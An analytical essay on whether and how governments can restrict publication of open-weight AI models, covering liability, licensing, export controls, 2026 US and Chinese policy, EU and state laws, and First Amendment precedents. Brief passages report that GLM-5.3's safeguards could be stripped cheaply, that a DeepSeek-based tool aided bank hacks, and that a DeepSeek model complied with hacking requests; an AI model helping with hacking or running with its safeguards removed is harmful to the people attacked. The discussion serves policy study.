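A government that decides Tern is too dangerous to publish has several legal tools. Most of them must be used before publication, because a court cannot recall copies from computers it cannot find.

| Tool | Whom it binds | What it can do after publication | Cost to lawful users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on using certain models | People and firms under the government's jurisdiction, in practice the law-abiding ones | Keep a model out of businesses and public agencies, but not away from criminals | They lose the model and may have to rebuild products around another |
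| Licence to publish | Developers in the country | Punish a developer who published without permission | They wait for every model and never get those the authority refuses |
| Mandatory testing before release | Developers in the country or supplying it | Tell defenders and buyers what the model can do | Delay, and expense that small developers may be unable to bear |
| Liability | Developers and hosts with assets a court can reach | Compensate victims and make hosts choose models carefully | Higher prices and fewer free models |
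| Export control | People who send controlled goods, software or knowledge abroad | Almost nothing about those weights, though it can slow the next model by limiting chips | Foreigners lose access, and citizens may too if the supplier cannot tell them apart |

Testing restricts developers only if a bad result prevents them from publishing, in which case it works as a licence. The penalty for failing therefore matters more than the tests. A commentary in Tech Policy Press calls banning open models "a terrible idea" but argues that their developers should still have to reduce foreseeable risks to an acceptable level. Developers can do this by monitoring users only if the model is closed, so the same duty could amount to a ban on publishing a model like Tern. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) warns that rules penalising open models would favour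 developers of closed models in the US and leave other countries to lead in open models.

Liability rules let developers decide whether to release weights but make them pay for any resulting harm. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products sold from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product, so people injured by a defective program can claim compensation without proving negligence. The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A university that publishes a model would probably escape liability, while a company that gives away weights to attract customers to its hosting service might not.

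Liability works better for a model that misreads X-rays than for one that helps someone commit mass murder. If courts valued each life at 10 million dollars, the damages for an attack that killed 10,000 people would be 100 billion dollars, which would bankrupt most developers. A company that can lose no more than it owns has too little reason to prevent a larger loss. Compulsory insurance would help, since the insurer would want to inspect the model first. The victims would also have to persuade a court that the model was defective, even though it had done what the murderer asked.

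### The American dispute of 2026

On 12 June, in the first American order of the year to restrict a model, the Commerce Department told Anthropic, an American company, that it needed a licence to export two of its models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to any foreign person, even one living in the United States. According to Khawam's *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026), Anthropic could not verify each user's nationality, so it switched off both models for all its customers worldwide. The order was meant for foreigners, but it cut off Americans too. The department removed the controls within four weeks, according to *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026), a brief from the Washington think tank FDD. The order could work only because the models were hosted, which let Anthropic cut off access.

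Chinese developers were publishing weights throughout this period. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reported in June that an interagency panel had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List, the Commerce Department's trade blacklist, but that the administration had held off to avoid friction with Beijing. Within days of Moonshot AI's launch of Kimi K3 in mid-July, officials were considering procurement restrictions, cybersecurity warnings and regulatory pressure to discourage American companies from using Chinese models, according to *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026). Reports that they might bar businesses from using the models altogether prompted the industry's July letter, and Anthropic also opposed such a ban.

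In August, discussion turned to trade blacklists and executive orders. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said that the government could sanction Chinese companies that copied American models through distillation. Tucker (2026) reports in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* that lawmakers called the administration's approach "ad-hoc". Zhou (2026) found in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that by mid-October the government had neither blacklisted an open-weight developer over distillation nor issued a general policy on it.

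Blacklisting would have done less than many people expected. The Entity List requires exporters to get a licence before sending controlled technology to a listed company, but it does not forbid anyone to download that company's files. Z.AI, also known as Zhipu, was already on the list when it published GLM-5.3, and Americans could still download the model. Listing Moonshot would make it harder for the company to buy chips, but a bank in Ohio could go on using Moonshot's Kimi K3.

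In April the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China began investigating American companies' use of Chinese models. In November they published a joint report comparing the models to Huawei and ZTE telecommunications equipment, which Congress paid 5 billion dollars to remove. The committees argue that models are harder to remove than radios, because companies can adapt and rename them and build them into other products without disclosing where they came from. The report's twelve recommendations include an American initiative to build open-weight models and a bar on Chinese models in federal contract work and sensitive functions of critical infrastructure, according to *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026).

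Much of this concerns dependence on China, a reasonable worry that has little to do with mass killing. The report's most relevant evidence is about hacking. According to the report, removing GLM-5.3's safeguards would cost a few thousand dollars in computing, and an attacker who breached several South Korean banks in the autumn reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model. Barring American contractors from using DeepSeek would not have protected the banks.

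On the day the committees reported, Reuters revealed that officials were considering a milder plan to make companies disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026). Airbnb, for instance, would have to say that its customer-service agent uses Alibaba's Qwen. The aim was to embarrass companies into dropping the models while avoiding a restriction that might anger industry or Beijing. It was unclear whether the plan would go further.

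By early December the American government had not banned businesses from using Chinese open-weight models or American developers from publishing weights, but it had acted to restrict the supply of computing power. In November it issued rules to limit remote access to advanced chips (ABC News, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*, 2026). A week later it blacklisted a Singaporean subsidiary of Alibaba and six companies linked to the firm Megaspeed on suspicion of diverting chips to China (ChinaTechNews, *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist*, 2026). On 2 December the Business Software Alliance, the software industry's trade group, was still urging Congress to preserve access to open-weight models (Dille, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*, 2026).

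### Laws in Europe and the United States

The European Union's AI Act gives open models a partial exemption. Developers of general-purpose models normally have to prepare technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model. They are exempt from this requirement if they publish the weights, describe the architecture and use a free and open-source licence. They must still have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of their training data.

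The exemption from documentation does not apply to models that pose what the Act calls systemic risk. The Act presumes such a risk if training took more than 10^25 arithmetical operations, and the European Commission can designate other models. The developer must then test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. A model that cost as much to train as Tern would almost certainly exceed the training threshold, so publishing its weights would not qualify the company for the exemption.

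Many open-weight models do not qualify for the exemption. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a licence is not free and open-source if it requires the largest users to get separate permission. Kimi K3's licence requires this of big hosting businesses.

The AI Act does not require developers to ask permission before publishing a model, but the Commission can order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and can fine the company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. Recalling a hosted model means turning it off, while recalling published weights means taking down the official files and pressing websites to remove copies. Özcan and colleagues are referring to this sort of gap when they write that open-weight models stretch existing frameworks to their limits.

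Three American states have laws on the most advanced AI models, and none of these laws bans or exempts open weights. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations and puts its main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. Letting others copy or modify a model counts as deploying it, so a company that published the weights would have to issue the same safety report as one that offered the model through a website. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, with the same revenue threshold and a 72-hour limit for reporting incidents. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect the same day and requires annual independent audits from 2028.

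California's law can still stop a release, but only if the company has already promised not to make it. A company whose framework promises to withhold any model that gives novices real help with biological weapons faces a fine of up to $1 million if it publishes such a model anyway. The reporting duties are weaker for open weights than they look, because a developer cannot report an incident it never hears about. The law also exempts small companies from its heaviest duties based on their revenue, which measures what they can afford but is little guide to how dangerous their models are.

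No US federal law prohibits publishing weights. In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the Commerce Department, advised the government to monitor open models for evidence of danger and not to restrict them yet. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration put export controls on the weights of some advanced closed models but excluded weights that anyone could download. The Trump administration abandoned that rule in May. The exclusion followed a long-standing principle of American export law, which generally does not control information that is freely available to the public. A company can therefore remove a file from export controls by publishing it. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, think China's support for open weights takes advantage of the fact that the United States has no legal tool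 for regulating them.

### China's openness and control

In July, Xi Jinping praised open source but also called for keeping AI secure and controllable. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, traces this pairing through years of official texts, including a regulation on generative AI that gives equal emphasis to development and security. He concludes that Beijing has not decided how to balance the two. It could stop Chinese companies from publishing weights, so it must have considered the risks of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 acceptable.

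Webster doubts that fear of dissidents will change this. Running the largest models takes millions of dollars' worth of hardware, and anyone using one to reach many Chinese citizens would need platforms that check identities. He thinks cyberattacks on Chinese interests are a more likely trigger. In July the commerce ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI to discuss limiting foreign access to their best models, and the options went as far as barring public release, according to *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security in Washington.

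On 16 October the ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers deploying models abroad if they contain restricted technology, but not access through websites, apps and programming interfaces. Open-source exports would get simpler licensing, and the controls would not cover technology already in the public domain. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) adds that the draft would prohibit exporting the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and of agents that serve defence or critical infrastructure. The draft would also prohibit exporting software that generates malicious code and restrict exports of tools for discovering security flaws, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export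 Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026).

Public consultation on the draft ended on 15 November with the final rules still pending, but exporters have had to register certain transfers since the day the draft appeared. CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* interprets the proposal as a potential shift away from Beijing's long-standing support for open models. The shift will be smaller than the title suggests if the simplified licences are easy to get, and larger if officials use them to hold back the best models. Cheung and Wang expect a tiered system between these outcomes, in which developers release basic models freely, submit frontier models to a security review, and keep the most sensitive ones within China.

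The US Commerce Department's June order treated a foreigner's use of Anthropic's servers as an export, while the Chinese ministry's draft would allow such use and control the transfer of the technology itself. China's approach makes more sense if the aim is to prevent misuse, since a host can still refuse a request or close an account. It also keeps foreign customers dependent on Chinese companies. Stallman would call that dependence unjust, though the Chinese government may consider it an advantage.

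### Restriction when other countries publish

Suppose two American developers, two Chinese developers and one from elsewhere each have an independent 30 per cent chance of publishing a model like Tern within a year. The chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.7^5, or about 83 per cent. An American law that stopped both American developers would reduce it to 1 − 0.7^3, or about 66 per cent. If China stopped its developers too, the chance would fall to 30 per cent.

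By this arithmetic, a national ban has some effect, but much less than a ban by both leading countries. The assumption of independence may overstate the ban's effect. If American developers withdrew, a Chinese company might be keener to publish because it would have less competition. But developers learn from one another's published weights, so closing one country's models could slow the rest. A more pessimistic argument, published in the legal forum Just Security, is that shutting down American open-weight development probably could not slow China and would redirect the spread of open AI towards Chinese models.

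R Street Institute's *Model Panic* asks whether restricting one supplier controls a capability or only decides who can get it easily. For hacking, the second answer looks increasingly right, since GLM-5.3 came close to matching Mythos Preview within five months. But making a capability harder to get, even for a year, is useful if the people who would misuse it are impatient or unskilled, or if governments use the time to prepare.

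Once weights are public, copies persist. In 2013 the US State Department ordered Defense Distributed, a Texas group, to take down its plans for a 3D-printable pistol. Users had already downloaded them about 100,000 times in two days, and the files stayed available on sharing sites. A language model is far larger than a set of gun plans and much harder to use without expensive equipment, so most people run the biggest models through a host. This gives a government one useful point of control, because it can require hosts on its territory to refuse certain requests or drop a model. A September article in Lawfare, a legal publication, noted that the debate in Washington has included making companies liable for hosting Chinese models. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) proposes abandoning export controls that fail in their aims, and it also directs attention to the firms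 that provide access.

Rules for hosts would affect a would-be poisoner who can pay for a hosted model but has no server to run one, but not a state-backed group. They will affect fewer people as smaller models become more capable. Lawful users would lose some privacy, because a host that must prevent misuse has to look at what its customers ask.

Export controls are even less effective on public weights. According to an article in Just Security, controlling open models would force developers to check who downloads them, which would destroy open access. Such controls would also do little about domestic misuse. Khawam agrees that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, but argues that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints.

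Restricting chips is the most obvious way for governments to slow the release of open weights. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that Moonshot usually leaves six months between major releases and expects that gap to grow to twelve months or more if it loses all its overseas computing. Most proposals for withholding weights could not achieve so long a delay. But chip controls are indiscriminate, holding back tutoring and translation along with virology, and they do not remove copies already published. They may also encourage the open releases they are meant to contain. Webster and Cheung and Wang all connect China's open releases to its shortage of chips. A company without enough processors to serve its customers can publish the weights and let others supply the hardware.

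Some people would rather have governments promote safer open-weight models than restrict open weights. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) calls for the American government to make such models a national priority. Businesses that now use Qwen because it is cheap would switch to good American models, but an attacker would have no reason to prefer a safer model and would choose whichever is most helpful.

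Testing is useful even when a government can't stop a release. CAISI has published five reports on Chinese open-weight models since January 2025, according to CNAS (2026). In one test, a DeepSeek model complied with every request for help with hacking and online scams, while comparable American models refused nearly all of them. A company can use that result when choosing a customer-service model, and a hospital can learn from it what kind of attack to expect.

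### Publication as speech

An American law against publishing weights would have to comply with the First Amendment. The closest precedents come from the 1990s, when the government classed encryption software as a munition and required a licence to send it abroad or post it online. Officials let the engineer Phil Karn export a book containing printed encryption code, but not a disk containing the same code, and in 1996 a federal judge upheld the decision.

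Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student in mathematics at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption method he had devised and its source code. He sued in 1995 after the State Department told him he needed a licence. In 1999, in *Bernstein v. Department of Justice*, a panel of the federal appeals court for the western states ruled two to one that the licensing rules were a prior restraint, a requirement to get official permission before speaking. American courts allow such restraints only with strict safeguards. Under *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 case about film censorship, a censor must decide quickly and must itself go to court to defend a refusal. The encryption rules let officials refuse a licence on vague grounds of national security, without firm deadlines or proper court review.

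*Bernstein* is a weak precedent for the claim that code is speech, though people often cite it as proof. The majority limited its ruling to source code, which cryptographers use to explain their ideas to one another, and did not decide whether machine-readable code has the same protection. The full court then withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules in January 2000 and the court never ruled again.

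Two later decisions have more authority. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers communicate with it, while accepting that the government may have good reason to regulate what code does. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a third court upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, even though the program was already widely available online. The court agreed that the program was speech, but the law was aimed at its function rather than its message, so the government needed a substantial interest and a rule that didn't burden much more speech than necessary.

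This reasoning applies only partly to weights. No programmer writes them to explain an idea, and nobody can read them as Bernstein's colleagues could read his code. They are more like the machine-readable code that the judges did not rule on. A better argument is that publishing weights is part of publishing research, because other scientists need them to check and extend a result. Readers also have rights. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans ask the post office in writing before it would deliver foreign communist propaganda. Someone who wanted to read Qwen's output might challenge a ban on running it on similar grounds.

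If weights count as speech, a court would probably treat a law against publishing Tern much as *Corley* treated the DVD program. A ban on releasing models that fail a defined test for whether they give practical help with pathogens would have a fair chance of being upheld, since its purpose would have nothing to do with Tern's opinions. A ban on all large open-weight models would burden far more speech than the danger required. A licensing scheme would also need the safeguards that the scheme in *Bernstein* lacked. Vagle would require such safeguards whether or not weights count as speech.

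No court seems to have ruled directly on whether the government can restrict the publication of model weights, and recent rulings on related questions leave the matter open. In January 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a law forcing TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or see it banned in the United States, accepting Congress's concern that China could collect data on millions of Americans. That concern hardly applies to a model running on an American company's own computers, which need not send anything to China. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, hearing a suit against the chatbot company Character.AI over a boy's suicide, declined at that early stage to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech.

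Sanctions raise a separate difficulty, because the American president's emergency economic powers do not extend to banning trade in "informational materials", an exception Congress wrote for books, films and similar works. In 2020 federal judges relied partly on this exception when they blocked President Trump's first attempt to ban TikTok. A developer or user could argue that freely published weights are informational materials too. That argument is untested, but because of it the administration has a reason to prefer chip controls, to which no such exception applies.

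### Who may decide

Even a lawful and effective restriction can be illegitimate if the wrong people impose it. A developer can usually choose to withhold its own model, and free-software principles allow this. Publishing is different because it exposes strangers to a risk they have not accepted, through a decision they cannot appeal. The developer has no authority over those strangers, and its profits may depend on what it decides.

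An industry group would know the technology and could act faster than a legislature, but its members would be competitors. If the leading closed developers agreed that nobody should publish capable weights, they would be agreeing to suppress their cheapest rivals, which antitrust law normally forbids. The group could reasonably write tests and share warnings, but a university or a small company abroad would have no reason to accept its verdict on a release.

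A state can claim to act for the people at risk, and voters can remove its leaders. But governments also want the best models for their own spies and armies, and may want to deny them to rivals or critics. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) quotes sources who said that in July the White House was deciding which companies could use the newest American models, a choice the developers had previously made. An official replied that the White House does not approve private companies' releases. If the White House does have this power and publishes no criteria for using it, a company that is refused access has no standard to cite in an appeal, and companies that want to keep their access have a strong reason to stay friendly with the administration.

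A fair procedure would start from a statute that lists the dangerous abilities. An agency independent of both the developers and the military would then apply it, give written reasons by a deadline, and answer to a court. Secret evidence may complicate this. Results showing exactly how Tern helps someone grow a pathogen cannot go into a public judgment, and the House committees put part of their case in a classified annex. Courts in several countries handle secret evidence by appointing lawyers with security clearance to challenge it for the excluded party, which is worse than an open hearing but much better than no hearing.

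If the agency wrongly blocks Tern, a court can reverse the decision and the public gets the model late, but no appeal can undo the result of wrongly permitting publication. This justifies keeping the weights closed while a court considers the case. But the wait also gives officials an easy way to suppress a model by delay, so the court's deadline matters as much as the agency's.

Decisions made in Washington, Beijing and a few companies affect people everywhere. Most governments will never have the resources to build a frontier model, as the first Just Security article observes, and many cannot afford to depend entirely on expensive proprietary ones. *Let’s make China work for us, securely* (2026), an Indian opinion article that ChinaTechNews reprinted in July, argues that a Chinese open-weight model on Indian hardware may leave India more independent than a hosted American one. A ministry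 that uses a hosted American model sends every query to a company under American jurisdiction. The argument is hard to dismiss after the June order, which cut off foreigners' access to two models overnight.

Countries without an AI developer have a stake in restricting open weights as well as in access to them, but they have no say in either decision. An engineered pathogen would reach Nairobi whoever published the model that helped create it, and Nairobi probably has fewer hospital beds than Boston.

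An international body could give them one, though none has the power to decide on releases. Since September the United States and China have had a dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for reporting incidents, AsiaOne reports, but the two countries do not represent anyone else. A body in which every member had a veto would block too many harmless models, for the reasons that Bostrom and colleagues' arithmetic suggests. A body that decided by majority would need the United States and China to accept being outvoted, and neither has shown any sign of doing so. Any such body would also need reliable tests. CNAS warns that without them some judgements will be wrong, and that an open model which passes "a badly drawn line" spreads around the world.

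A bargain like the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty might be easier to reach. The treaty promised access to peaceful nuclear technology to states that gave up nuclear weapons. Similarly, countries that agreed not to publish or distribute the few models most useful for mass killing could receive guaranteed hosted access, or copies with the dangerous knowledge removed. The filtered copies would be more dependable than hosted access, because neither Washington nor Beijing could later order them shut off.
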